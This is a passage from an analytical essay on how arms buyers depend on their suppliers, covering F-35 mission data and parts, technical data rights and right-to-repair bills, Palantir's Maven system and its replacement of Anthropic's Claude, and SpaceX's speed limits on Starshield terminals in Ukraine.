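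How quickly the file goes out of date therefore depends mostly on the enemy. On routine patrols over the Baltic, a year-old file might cause little trouble. In a war, both sides change their radar settings to confuse each other, and Sweetman expects updates to be "rapid and frequent". A two-month-old file could then be a serious handicap, even in a fully armed jet in perfect mechanical condition.

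### "There is no kill switch"

The official denials of March 2025 were all about whether the F-35 could be shut off remotely. On 5 March Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said he had no indication that this was possible and that the F-35 "is not a remote-controlled aircraft". Two days later the Swiss defence department said nobody could block the jets through outside interference with their electronics, and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use its weapons in its own defence. Lockheed Martin referred reporters to these statements. On 18 March the JPO said, "There is no kill switch", and added that it remained committed to giving all users full support.

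*You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, published by the defence news site TWZ (The War Zone), had already given the best-known reply. It agreed that there was no evidence of a switch, but argued that the United States could get much the same result by ending support, if more slowly, then still "soon enough", because it controls the channels for parts, networks and mission data. Sweetman made a similar argument based on mission data alone. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch* went further and claimed that losing the logistics network could make the jet impossible to fly. The 2023 test contradicts that claim, at least for the first week.

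The officials and their critics were mostly discussing different things. Vansina himself mentioned that the programme relies on parts circulating between countries, and the Swiss statement conceded that full independence would require developing every system in Switzerland, which it called unrealistic. When TWZ asked the JPO how a country could be disconnected, it replied by praising the partnership. The JPO's promise of continued support may well have been sincere, but a later president could drop it.

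The evidence against a hidden switch is decent but incomplete. Buyers cannot check the source code, which the Pentagon itself has not acquired. DOT&E reported that testers carried out only three of nine planned cyber tests in fiscal year 2025 and had access only to aircraft that would never fly again. A better reason to doubt that a switch exists is that American squadrons fly almost the same jet, so an enemy who found the switch could use it against them. TWZ makes a similar point about sabotage through the logistics network, which would breach contracts and might endanger the rest of the fleet. This reasoning is weaker at ruling out a block built only into exported jets, though nobody has produced evidence of one.

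Justin Bronk, an air-power researcher at the British think tank RUSI, accepted that the dependence was real but thought the debate had focused on the wrong item. If a European air force also gets its targeting, satellite communications and missiles from the United States, he wrote, mission data "isn't your main problem". Buying a different fighter would solve little for that air force. His argument is weaker for a country that has its own missiles and intelligence and lacks only the data for its F-35s.

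Greg Bagwell, a former Royal Air Force officer, said the dependence was partly mutual and noted that Britain's BAE Systems earned 42 percent of its revenue in the United States in 2023, against 26 percent at home. By Hirschman's reasoning, those figures are a weakness for Britain, because they show how much its largest arms company would lose in a dispute with the United States. The American need for parts that BAE makes, however, would help Britain.

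### From day 1 to year 2

No government is publicly known to have lost support for F-35s already in service. Turkey lost its place in the programme before it could take its jets home. Any timeline for the effects of a cutoff is therefore partly guesswork. The one below assumes that the United States ends all support and that the client keeps its national server and keeps flying at a normal peacetime rate.

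| Time since cut-off | What changes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Parts deliveries, new software and American work on mission data stop. Jets, weapons and existing files still work. | Documented: the logistics network has no link to flight controls. Inferred: everything stops at once. |
| Days 2–30 | Squadrons fly from their own servers and stocks. | Partly documented: officials gave a figure of 30 days, but the 2023 test covered six flying days. |
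| Months 2–3 | Missing records pile up. Mechanics strip some jets to repair others. | Inferred from normal record problems and limited stocks. |
| Months 3–6 | The next mission data file does not arrive. Jets get worse at identifying radars that have changed. | Documented: a file normally takes about three months to make. Inferred: the effect, which depends on the enemy. |
| Months 6–12 | Broken electronic units that the client may not open ground more jets. | Documented: these units go back to designated facilities. Inferred: the timing. |
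| Year 2 | A smaller fleet flies easier missions. Its software falls a version or two behind. | Inferred. |

The software version probably matters least in these two years, since older American jets have flown longer than that on one version. Losing the supply of spare parts would do more harm. TWZ reports that many of the jet's "black boxes" are sealed because of export controls and that user countries have nobody who knows how to repair them. Smuggling parts would help less than it helped Iran, because even small components have to fit very precisely.

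How soon the shortage would affect the client depends on its stock of spare parts, and the records of that stock are poor. D'Urso (2026) reports in *Pentagon Still Cannot Account for Billions of Dollars in F-35 Spare Parts* that more than 17,000 parts worth at least $1.3 billion are missing from official records.

TWZ expects jets to become unusable "quickly", but doesn't say how many weeks or months that would take. This may be too pessimistic, since American analysts underestimated how long mechanics could keep Iran's F-14s flying. But improvising repairs on the F-35 is much harder, and it would probably decline faster than the F-14s did. A client could slow the decline by flying less, but its pilots would then get less practice.

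A client that lost support on the first day of a one-month war could fight most of the war with what it already had if its mission data were up to date. The United States could do more damage in such a short war by also withholding intelligence and satellite links.

### Israel, the data filters and the Dutch claim

Israel has much better terms than any other foreign operator. It may run its F-35s outside ALIS and ODIN, install its own software on them and do the deepest level of overhaul itself. It also has a special test aircraft. Israel still gets spare parts from abroad, so The Aviationist goes too far in calling its system fully independent, though TWZ thinks Israel has some additional source of parts. The US Air Force also lists Israel among the countries that pay for the mission data work at Eglin, and Mid Bay News says it joined recently, through the US government's programme for selling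 arms abroad. How much of Israel's mission data comes from Eglin is not public.

After a cut-off, Israel could keep its software current and its records in order, and its workshops could repair more, but parts would still run short eventually. The case also shows that the usual restrictions are not technically necessary. The US government agreed to relax them for Israel and could do the same for other buyers.

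Other partners have won protection for their data. According to Pentagon documents cited in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't* (Insinna, 2019), at least two countries feared that ALIS would show the United States and Lockheed Martin when and where their jets were flying. They threatened to leave the programme or stop sending data unless the Pentagon fixed this. The admiral who ran the programme said he had never heard such a threat. But in August 2018 the Pentagon gave Lockheed Martin a $26 million contract for a system that lets each country control what it sends, and partners began using it in 2019.

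If the documents are right, the partners had some leverage of their own when the programme wanted their orders and data. They gained privacy, because a filter limits how much a supplier can observe, but a country that hides its flying hours still has to order parts from the same pool. Lockheed Martin also built the filter, so the partners have to trust the company they wanted to keep out, unless they can inspect its work. The Netherlands and others have separately restricted access to parts of their mission data work, though it is still done in the United States.

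In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, suggested a more drastic option, saying on a radio station's podcast that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone". Jailbreaking a device means removing the vendor's software locks so that it will run programs the vendor has not approved. Tuinman gave no details. Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, thought he might have been speaking figuratively, or about something the Netherlands could attempt in future.

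Even if the F-35 can be unlocked, doing so would help less than it seems to. Someone would still have to write and test new software for the jet and produce mission data without the laboratories in Florida. The jet would also need the same spare parts as before. Trevithick adds that Lockheed Martin might sue, and that Washington might respond by ending any remaining support. A government would therefore be unlikely to try it until relations had already collapsed.

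Tuinman also said, to less attention, that the F-35 in its current state, without further updates, was still a better aircraft than other fighters. A buyer that believes this may hold out longer against American pressure, because it expects its air force to remain useful for some time after a cut-off. It also has less reason to buy a different jet beforehand.

### Who could order a cut-off, and who would carry it out

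Lockheed Martin controls most of the F-35 work that only its own engineers know how to do. It wrote the aircraft's software, the logistics system and the planning tools, and TWZ attributes much of the company's control over maintenance to the technical data rights it has kept. It also owns a pool of support equipment, from hand tools to engine hoists, and moves it between squadrons around the world. The company has a role in mission data too. According to Sweetspot's *F-35 "Lightning II" Training Systems and Simulation*, the Pentagon plans to pay it, without competition, to maintain the equipment and software tools of the American and partner laboratories from 2032 to 2037 and to supply support staff for them.

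The US government decides who may buy the F-35, licenses exports, and sets the rules about testing and American citizenship at Eglin, where an Air Force unit runs the laboratories. It also owns the spare parts in the global pool.

If Lockheed Martin acted alone against an ally, it could delay software, answer repair questions slowly or hold back equipment, but it could not close the laboratories or cancel the ally's membership. Acting alone would also break its obligations to the Pentagon, by far its most important customer for the jet, and the company would have little to gain. Lockheed also could not restore support to an ally that Washington had cut off, because it would need export licences to ship parts and has no authority to issue mission data.

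The US government could stop nearly all support for a country's F-35s even if Lockheed Martin objected, though it would probably need the company's staff in Fort Worth to disconnect the country from the global server. Other governments can make this easier or harder. When the United States removed Turkey from the programme in 2019, the other partners supported the decision, and Turkish companies that had made F-35 parts for years lost their contracts. Removing one of the larger European partners would be much harder, because the programme would have to replace that country's factories while allies objected.

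## Repair data, contractor staff and support contracts

Even the US Air Force, which is not at risk of an export ban, cannot maintain its F-35s without Lockheed Martin, partly because the company's engineers have knowledge that Air Force mechanics lack. An air force with working aircraft, current software and enough spare parts can still be unable to treat a corroded panel if it lacks the approved method or if only the manufacturer's staff are trained in it.

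A squadron that depends on a vendor's staff and repair knowledge needs them again each time something new breaks, whereas software that already runs will keep running without its developers. But repair knowledge is easier to acquire than software is to recreate. Iran's mechanics learned to keep the F-14 flying by trial and error, and nobody could reconstruct eight million lines of source code that way.

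### Who may use the drawings

Technical data is the written part of this knowledge, such as drawings, manuals, parts lists and instructions for making and testing components. A client needs both a copy of the data and the legal right to use it. In American defence contracts, that right mostly depends on who paid to develop the component, as GAO explains in its September 2025 study. If the government paid for all of it, the government gets unlimited rights and may give the drawings to anyone. If the company paid, the government generally can read the drawings but can't make the part from them or give them to a rival manufacturer.

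Federal law gives the Pentagon unlimited rights to the data it needs to operate, maintain and install equipment and to train people on it, regardless of who paid to develop the equipment. The same law excludes "detailed manufacturing or process data", and the Pentagon and manufacturers often disagree about what that covers. For example, a depot might need to know a coating's ingredients and curing temperature to strip and recoat a worn engine part. The depot would call this maintenance data, while the manufacturer could reply that it describes how to make the part. GAO has asked Congress to consider settling what the exclusion covers.

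The Pentagon must also order the data in enough detail. With the fullest set of drawings, a competent factory could copy an item without the designer's help. In the past the Pentagon often planned to have contractors maintain its weapons, so it saw little need to buy that much detail. By the time a service changes its mind, the weapon is in use and only one company can supply the missing data. GAO calls the result vendor lock: a buyer that lacks the data, or the rights to it, has to rely on one supplier under contracts nobody else can bid for. This is a case of hold-up in which the Pentagon is the side that cannot easily go elsewhere.

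### Five weapons and their makers

GAO studied five American programmes between March 2024 and September 2025. It read their plans and contracts and interviewed the officials who run them and the people who do the repairs. All five had some form of vendor lock.

| Programme | What the service could not do alone | What happened | What it tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| F/A-18 fighter | Buy certain radio cables from anyone but their maker | Repairs follow the maker's schedule | Taking cables from grounded jets |
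| F-35 fighter | Repair serious corrosion | Too few contractor staff, so repairs take longer | Buying the data bit by bit |
| Littoral Combat Ship | Replace a crane's motor without the manufacturer present | A wait of two and a half weeks, which officials considered quick | Contracts directly with the makers of components |
| Stryker armoured vehicle | Get unlimited rights to data on the basic vehicle | A support contract without competition, about $534 million over five years | Favouring bidders who offered data on a new gun system |
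| Virginia-class submarine | Repair some components without their makers | Delays, and parts taken from other submarines | Stocking parts that take long to make |

GAO picked programmes with known data problems, so its five cases cannot show how common vendor lock is. A Pentagon survey of more than 200 programmes, which GAO cites, gives a better idea. Half of those that replied lacked data or rights in ways that hindered competitive buying or repairs by the government's own staff. Nearly half had been quoted a price for data that they did not consider fair and reasonable.

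In March 2025 the F-35 programme was still in the process of buying an illustrated parts breakdown, a basic set of drawings that show how each assembly comes apart and identify every piece. The Marine Corps had declared its first F-35 squadron ready for combat in 2015, so American mechanics had worked on the jet for almost ten years without the Pentagon owning such a document.

When Lockheed Martin does deliver data, the copy is often out of date. An official told GAO that the programme receives fixed copies from the contractor's systems and must pay for access to those systems to get the current version. This puts the Pentagon in much the same position as a client of a hosted AI model, which also depends on access to the vendor's systems.

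Clients also need people who can check what they receive. F/A-18 officials inspect a 5 percent sample of each data delivery and send the whole delivery back if they find an error. They have rejected 80 percent of deliveries because the contractor put the wrong legal markings on them. GAO warns that a programme with poor records of what it owns may buy the same rights twice.

Two programmes got much better terms. The Navy obtained a full set of F/A-18 drawings when it ordered its last batch of the aircraft, though the manufacturer kept the first right to do some of the work. The Army got complete data for the Stryker's new gun system by making data a criterion for choosing the winning bidder. In both cases the service still had an order to place. This fits what Pentagon specialists told GAO, that programmes have the most leverage early on.

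### Paying for readiness that did not come

The F-35's support contracts show what a supplier can gain from this position. GAO reported in June 2026 that the share of time that American F-35s could fly all their missions fell from 38 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 25 percent in 2025. The share of time that they could fly at least one mission fell from 67 to 44 percent. Annual operating and support costs, adjusted for inflation, rose from $4.3 billion in 2021 to $6.2 billion in 2024. The fleet was also growing fast, so the higher total doesn't prove that anyone overcharged.

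The F-35 programme office pays Lockheed Martin extra fees for meeting targets meant to improve readiness, but from 2020 to 2023 it set some of the targets far below what the services needed. The Air Force wanted its F-35s fit for every mission 72 percent of the time, but the company could start earning part of its fee at 40 percent in 2020 and at 52 percent in 2023. For the Navy's version in 2021, the threshold was 7 percent, while the requirement was 75 percent. According to GAO, the Pentagon has paid hundreds of millions of dollars in such fees since 2020 without getting the readiness it wanted. GAO suggested penalties for poor performance, higher thresholds or no incentive fees.

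The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the DoD's Oversight of Contractor Performance* (2025) examines the next support contract, which began in June 2024 with a six-month term worth $1.6 billion. The programme office and Lockheed Martin could not agree on profit, fees or performance incentives for the following year. But in December the office awarded the company another $3.4 billion before settling the terms, and this part of the contract contained no performance incentives. The two sides reached a final agreement in August 2025, but it still did not cover all the services' readiness requirements.

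By July 2025 the Pentagon had paid Lockheed Martin $1.7 billion under this contract without any deduction, although readiness was below the services' minimum on all three measures. The Pentagon had more than 700 F-35s to keep flying and no other supplier to turn to, so it presumably had less bargaining power than an ordinary customer, which might have let the contract lapse while negotiating.

The inspector general put much of the blame on the programme office, which had left measurable requirements out of the contract and failed to enforce rules on inspecting materials and reporting government property. DoD OIG's *Summary Report* (2026) found recurring problems with contract oversight and inventory across 12 earlier audits and evaluations. Better management could therefore have improved Lockheed Martin's performance even without the government owning more data.

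The programme office began a recovery plan in June 2025. It estimates that the services must spend about $13.7 billion more than planned by 2031, including $7.3 billion on spare parts and repair materials. It aims to have F-35s fit for at least one mission 80 percent of the time, and for all missions 65 percent of the time, by 2030. The plan addresses every problem that GAO had identified in earlier work except access to technical data. GAO first urged the Pentagon to draw up a long-term strategy on technical data in 2014. A strategy appeared in July 2025, but GAO still considers its recommendation only partly met. Since 2014 GAO has made 46 recommendations on supporting the F-35, and by March 2026 the Pentagon had carried out 14.

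A contractor's power over its own government thus shows up as higher prices, slower repairs and fees that depend little on results. This falls well short of a political veto, since Lockheed Martin earns money when F-35s fly, regardless of the war's purpose. The missing repair data matter more for an allied air force, which faces the same prices and queues and whose workshops are no better prepared to work alone if Washington orders the contractor's staff home.

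### The right-to-repair bills

In the United States, the right to repair means the military's right to fix its own equipment and to have the data it needs to do so. Its supporters include officers as well as politicians. Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026) reports on a letter that the Marine Corps' second-in-command sent while Congress was considering the annual defence bill.

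In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee added a right-to-repair amendment to its version of the annual defense authorization bill. According to Federal News Network's *HASC advances right to repair proposal, industry pushes back* (2026), the Pentagon would by default receive government-purpose rights to all technical data and software delivered under future contracts. These rights would let it share the material with other companies working for the government, but not for commercial use. A contractor that wanted tighter limits would have to list each item and show that it had paid for the development itself. If the contractor failed to provide this evidence, the Pentagon would get the rights automatically.

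Contractors say that data they developed with their own money are among their most valuable property, and that sharing them would help rivals take their business. The committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, argued that the amendment would force companies to choose between protecting their intellectual property and working with the Pentagon, that many would leave, and that those that stayed would charge more. GAO accepts part of this argument, noting that some companies refuse to bid when the government demands more data than it needs.

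Sara Jacobs, a Democrat who supported the amendment, replied that the Pentagon wanted to pay a fair price for the data and that trade secrets would stay protected. She added that GAO had looked for a case in which the government had compromised a contractor's intellectual property and found none. The chairman's own draft offered a mediation process for disputes, which Jacobs called a loophole.

Rogers's warning is most convincing for companies that sell mainly to civilians, such as software firms, because they can do without military contracts. It is weaker for Lockheed Martin, which can sell the F-35 only to governments. The amendment would also do less for existing weapons than its supporters might hope, because it concerns rights to data that a contractor delivers, and the Pentagon would still have to order and pay for drawings it never received. The House committee seems to have seen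 this problem, since it also asked the Pentagon for a list of the most important missing F-35 data rights and an estimate of their cost, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Approves $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA With ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

Congress left major right-to-repair reforms out of the previous year's bill, and a senior Army official said afterwards that the service would have to be "very narrow" in what it asked for (Defense Daily, *Army Taking ‘More Refined’ Approach On Push For Right To Repair Reforms*). In 2026 both the House and the Senate bills contained right-to-repair provisions. But Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that Rogers, while the final text was still under negotiation, doubted that major changes would survive. *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic, 2026) describes the industry's fear of losing revenue as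 well as control of its intellectual property. Repairs account for a large part of what a maker earns from a weapon, so contractors would probably resist reform even if their intellectual property were fully protected.

### Another company's model inside Maven

AI companies mostly fund their own research, so under the usual American rule the Pentagon would have a weak claim to their technical data. The Pentagon also often buys their models through an integrator, which adds a second company with knowledge it lacks.

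The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the American software company Palantir operates for the Pentagon. Maven collects intelligence from many sources, helps analysts find objects of military interest and speeds up decisions about targets. Until 2026 it relied on Anthropic's Claude for part of this work. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reports that Palantir's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion.

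Palantir's work for the American military extends well beyond Maven. In the summer of 2025 the Army signed an enterprise agreement that replaced 75 contracts and allows it to buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software and services over ten years, though it has not promised to spend that money. The agreement gives the Army bulk prices and quicker orders, but it also removes many of the occasions when an office would have had to compare Palantir with a rival.

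The company is also known for its forward deployed engineers, who work beside its customers, including in military headquarters. An intelligence officer can tell one of them that a map shows the wrong reports, and the engineer can change the software that week. The unit gets a tool that suits its work, but over time the engineer may become the only person who knows why the tool works as it does. If the engineers left, the software would continue to run, but the staff would find it harder to change anything or trace a fault. Field service representatives play a similar role in an F-35 squadron, though a mechanic there may be able to find the answer in a manual.

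Maven may have made headquarters dependent in another way. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, reports a claim by Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, that planning a day with 1,000 strikes used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. If those 50 people worked eight hours a day for ten days, that is a thousandfold reduction in working hours. Sankar sells the product, so the claim may be exaggerated. But a headquarters that had cut its planning staff to match even a tenth of that reduction could not easily go back to the old method if it lost Maven.

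### What has to be redone when the model changes

In February 2026, after a dispute over limits on military use, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and gave itself six months to stop using Claude. A Reuters source said Palantir would have to replace Claude in Maven with another model and rebuild parts of its software. Much of the surrounding system has been built around the old model's behaviour, so replacing it takes more than sending the same questions to a different model.

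The work begins with the prompts, the written instructions that software sends to a model along with the user's question. A prompt might be an instruction to list every vehicle in a report with its position, and to leave the position blank if the report gives none. The old model may have done this reliably, while the new one writes "unknown". A person would hardly notice the difference, but a program designed to read only coordinates or a blank may fail. Maven uses several prompts and workflows (sequences of automated steps) that its engineers built with Claude, according to Reuters.

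Small differences add up in long workflows. Suppose a workflow has ten steps that fail independently, and any failed step ruins the result. If the old model gets each step right 98 percent of the time, the whole workflow succeeds about 82 percent of the time. If the new model gets each step right 95 percent of the time, the workflow succeeds only about 60 percent of the time. The engineers can recover much of the difference by rewriting the prompts, but they have to find the weak steps first.

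The team has to test the new model by running old cases with known answers through it and comparing the results. Tests written for the old model mostly cover mistakes it tended to make, so they can miss new ones. If the old model sometimes left out units and the new one sometimes invents them, the testers need new cases and officers who can judge which errors matter.

The Pentagon must then accredit the changed system. Before software can run on a classified network, an official has to sign an authority to operate, accepting the security risk on the department's behalf. Accreditation is quicker if another office has already approved the new model on the same network.

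Finally, users have to learn when to trust the new model. An analyst who has used Claude for a year knows roughly which summaries need checking, but much of that experience does not carry over. Some users may welcome the change. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. Michael was not a neutral judge, because he had led the case for dropping Anthropic.

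### How long it took to remove Claude

The six months ended in late August. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that Maven had moved "months ago".

In *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, an official says in October that the department has stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the work told the BBC that the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before, for intelligence and in operations against Iran. Some described Claude as part of Maven. Michael could still be right about Maven if the remaining use was mostly elsewhere, but the BBC's sources clearly thought Claude mattered more, and for longer, than he suggested.

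Either way, the full removal took more than seven months. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former defence official, told the BBC this showed that such models "are not just plug and play". Sankar said on 11 October that Claude had already been replaced with no operational impact. Palantir has a commercial interest in saying so, since the ease of switching models is one of its selling points.

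Both of them may be right, because staff could keep using Claude until a new model was ready. The phase-out began one day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Claude remained available for use in that war. Anthropic had also promised to help with a smooth transition. The episode therefore gives a fair idea of how long an orderly replacement takes for a client with a large budget and several developers eager for its business. Losing the model suddenly on the first day of the war would have been a much harder test.

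### Palantir or the model's developer

By October the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as models with freely available weights such as Nvidia's Nemotron. According to Sankar, the people who build applications in Palantir's software choose which model to use. If that works as he describes, each model developer has become fairly easy to replace, and they all have to go through Palantir, the integrator.

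Maven also continued with other companies after an earlier departure, when Google, which had worked on the original Project Maven, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. In March 2026, weeks after the order to remove Claude, the Pentagon was reportedly making Maven a "program of record", which makes it easier to adopt across the military (Semafor, *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system*, 2026). Anthropic lost a client through the dispute, and Palantir came out of it more firmly established.

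Replacing Palantir would be a much bigger job. The client could keep its intelligence reports, but it would have to rebuild the connections to each source, the rules about who may see what, the maps and the automated workflows, and then train staff at many headquarters on a new system. An anonymous official quoted by Vincent suggests how useful such connections are. The official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home, and blamed the Pentagon's general AI platform, which could not run agents or reach the official's inbox. This is one person's impression, and the models also differed.

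A developer can still hold more leverage for a time. Michael admitted that the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model, and while it did, Palantir had no replacement ready for Claude. The same could happen again if one developer moved far ahead of the others or was the only one approved for a particular network. Better coding models could also weaken integrators by making their connections easier to copy.

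For now, Palantir probably has more bargaining power than the Pentagon, but mainly over prices and renewals, much like Lockheed Martin. There is little sign that it could refuse an order. When the government told it to give up Claude, it complied. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, warned in March that technology companies that "screw the military" could get their technology nationalised, so he evidently thinks the government has a remedy against vendors that push too hard.

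## Satellite and cloud services that a vendor can limit during a war

A satellite link or cloud service works only while its provider keeps it running, and it stops within seconds if the provider cuts it off. Palantir's software, by contrast, would still run the next morning if the company's engineers walked out of a headquarters.

The provider can also restore a service as fast as it cut it off. An air force that runs short of parts under an embargo needs months to recover after the embargo ends, but a satellite company can disconnect a client for one night, watch the reaction and reconnect it in the morning. This makes a cut-off easier to threaten, because whoever orders it can reverse it without lasting damage to the client's equipment. A provider can also block some uses and leave the rest alone, so a soldier who tests the link on the ground may find nothing wrong with it.

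| Limit by | What the provider checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The position of the terminal | Starlink satellite internet does not work over Russia |
| Speed | How fast that position changes | Ukrainian drones from October 2026 |
| User | The account or the terminal's number | A list of approved terminals in Ukraine, early 2026 |
| Purpose | Business records, complaints, press reports | Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit, 2025 |

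It is hard for a provider to check what a satellite terminal is being used for, so it may restrict service based on something it can measure, such as speed. A terminal moving faster than any lorry is probably on an aircraft. But the provider cannot use speed alone to distinguish a drone on its way to attack a supply convoy from one intercepting a missile headed for a city.

### How a speed limit works

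Starlink belongs to SpaceX, the American rocket company that Elon Musk runs. It has more than 11,000 satellites in low orbit, which relay internet traffic to small flat dishes called terminals. Each satellite crosses the sky in minutes, so a dish has to keep switching between satellites, and it needs to know its own location to do so. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk reportedly throttled Starlink for Ukraine’s drones* explains that the dish finds its position by GPS and reports its coordinates and speed to SpaceX's servers. The company can then write a software rule that disconnects any dish above a chosen speed. This explanation comes from a consumer technology site rather than SpaceX, but speed is simple to calculate from changes in position. A dish that moves 447 metres in ten seconds is travelling at 161 kilometres an hour (100 miles an hour).

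To apply the rule in only one region, the software also checks whether the dish is inside a mapped boundary. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said specialists had run terminals at 180 km/h in the European Union without losing the connection, according to *Мъск пак ограничи Starshield за Украйна* (2026), a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега. If the test was sound, the limit Ukraine encountered in October 2026 depended on location as well as speed and could not have been caused by a general fault in the terminals.

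Ukraine's technicians can modify a Starlink terminal, but they cannot change the software on SpaceX's servers. By contrast, the Dutch minister's idea of jailbreaking an F-35 involved an aircraft that the Netherlands had in its own hangars.

### Two limits in one autumn

SpaceX offers two services in Ukraine over the same satellites. Starlink is commercial, while Starshield is for governments and armed forces and has stronger encryption and its own terminals.

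Starlink terminals did not work over Russian-occupied land, over water or above 100 km/h, according to a 2023 report in The Economist relayed by iPress in *Starlink блокує роботу над водою і окупованою територією*. Early in 2026 SpaceX introduced a much lower speed limit for commercial terminals in Ukraine and began to disconnect any that were not on an approved list. Kyiv had wanted these measures because Russian troops were mounting smuggled terminals on drones. Ukraine relied on Starshield, which still worked at high speed, for drones that needed to fly fast.

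On the night of 13 to 14 October 2026, Starshield terminals on moving vehicles and drones began to lose their connection. Ukrainian forces had no warning and had to cancel missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. Within about a day the terminals worked again on the move, but only up to roughly 160 km/h. The limit may have been lower at times, as Michael Kofman, who studies the war at the Carnegie Endowment, put it below 130 km/h on 20 October. On 22 October President Trump announced that Musk had restored the service, but Ukrainian military sources told Reuters that he had not. On 24 October Ukraine's defence ministry reported stable connections above 400 km/h.

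The second limit took effect more slowly. Denys Sienik, who heads Ukraine's embassy in Washington, said it had spread over several days until it covered the whole front line (UA.News' *Starshield speed limits apply throughout Ukraine and along the front lines*). When Zelensky announced it on 12 November, he said the military had already investigated and ruled out random errors. A gradual limit takes longer to detect because the first drone losses look like they were caused by Russian jamming or a loose cable.

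In late November Zelensky said that speeds were back to normal over land Ukraine holds but still limited over occupied territory, according to *Рубіо*, from Voice of America's Ukrainian service (Голос Америки). On 2 December Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, still spoke of speed limits, though he called the service Starlink (Европейская правда's *Сибига* (2026)).

Pilots found the second limit erratic. Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes drones that sometimes reached 125 miles an hour over occupied areas and at other times lost the link at low speed. A pilot can plan around a fixed limit, but if the limit keeps changing, he has to fly well below it or risk losing the drone.

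### What the limit did to Ukraine's drones

The limit mainly affected mid-range strike drones and interceptors. It did not affect most of Ukraine's short-range drones, which fly by radio or trail a fibre-optic cable, or the long-range drones that attack refineries inside Russia, where neither SpaceX service works.

The mid-range drones attack supply lorries, trains and troops in occupied territory. The pilot watches a video feed over the satellite link and steers towards targets that may be moving. He loses both the picture and control if the drone exceeds the speed limit, but flying slower gives Russian air defences longer to shoot. Crossing 150 kilometres of occupied land takes a drone 45 minutes at 200 km/h and 56 minutes at 160 km/h. One pilot told the Journal that he now needed more drones to hit the same target.

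The speed limit affected interceptors more. Russia has begun attacking cities with jet-powered versions of its Shahed drone, which Сега reports fly at about 330 to 600 km/h. An interceptor limited to 160 km/h that chases a drone flying at 400 km/h falls four kilometres further behind every minute, so it can succeed only if it is already in the right place. Zelensky told European leaders that Russia launches these drones from occupied territory and that Ukraine cannot use aircraft to hunt them near the front (UNN's *Starshield restrictions hinder the interception of Russian drones*). By the time the drones reach Ukrainian-held land, where interceptors can again fly at full speed, it is often too late to stop them. The partial restoration in November therefore helped Ukraine less than the size of the restored area would suggest.

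Nobody has published figures for the drones or interceptions lost. Most accounts of the damage come from Ukrainian officers, who want the limit lifted. But their accounts are consistent, and the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, took them seriously. It thought further disruption could endanger Ukraine's counterattacks and its strikes on supply lines, according to РБК-Украина's *Перебои Starshield могут помешать Украине сдерживать наступление РФ и проводить контратаки* (2026).

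The Journal found units trying several substitutes. Mobile phone networks cover only some areas and are easier to jam. Mesh networks, in which drones relay a signal to one another, need expensive equipment and often delay the video. The European satellite company OneWeb has far fewer satellites and more expensive terminals. Service from HiSKY, an Israeli provider, works even inside Russia, but specialists have to attend each mission, so Ukraine is likely to save it for the most valuable targets. Changing the communications system of an existing drone often means sending it back to the factory. An army can make these changes over a year or so, but not fast enough to replace a link that fails overnight.

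### Who gave the order

SpaceX runs the network, so its engineers almost certainly applied the limits. The dispute is over who told them to.

The first detailed account of the October limit suggested that it came from the US government. Two American officials and one Western official told Reuters that Pentagon leaders had received a message from inside the White House that Ukraine's Starshield service needed to be slowed, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. They did not say who had sent the message. A senior Ukrainian official said that Kyiv had heard the same thing after calling people in Washington.

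A few days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had given the order (Hindustan Times' *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*). Some of its sources said he had acted alone, but one said he had first talked to senior officials, including Trump. During the uproar that followed, SpaceX representatives called the White House to propose that both sides say the company and the administration had coordinated beforehand.

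Everyone named has denied responsibility. Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield, so any limits are up to the military and ultimately the president. Cybernews' *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone defense?* quotes Trump as saying "it wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon". Defence secretary Pete Hegseth said his department had issued no directive and that Starlink could make decisions about its own terms of service. The White House also mentioned a technical malfunction, according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026), a digest of other outlets' reporting.

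Delo.ua's *Контракт на Starshield истекает* reports that Musk later admitted limiting Starlink. He said Ukraine was using it for drone attacks that kill people, which broke the terms of service and could make the satellites a lawful military target for Russia. Vivdych (2026), in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*, notes that Musk maintains he restricted only Starlink, not Starshield. The distinction matters legally but may mean little in practice, since Starshield's traffic passes over Starlink's satellites.

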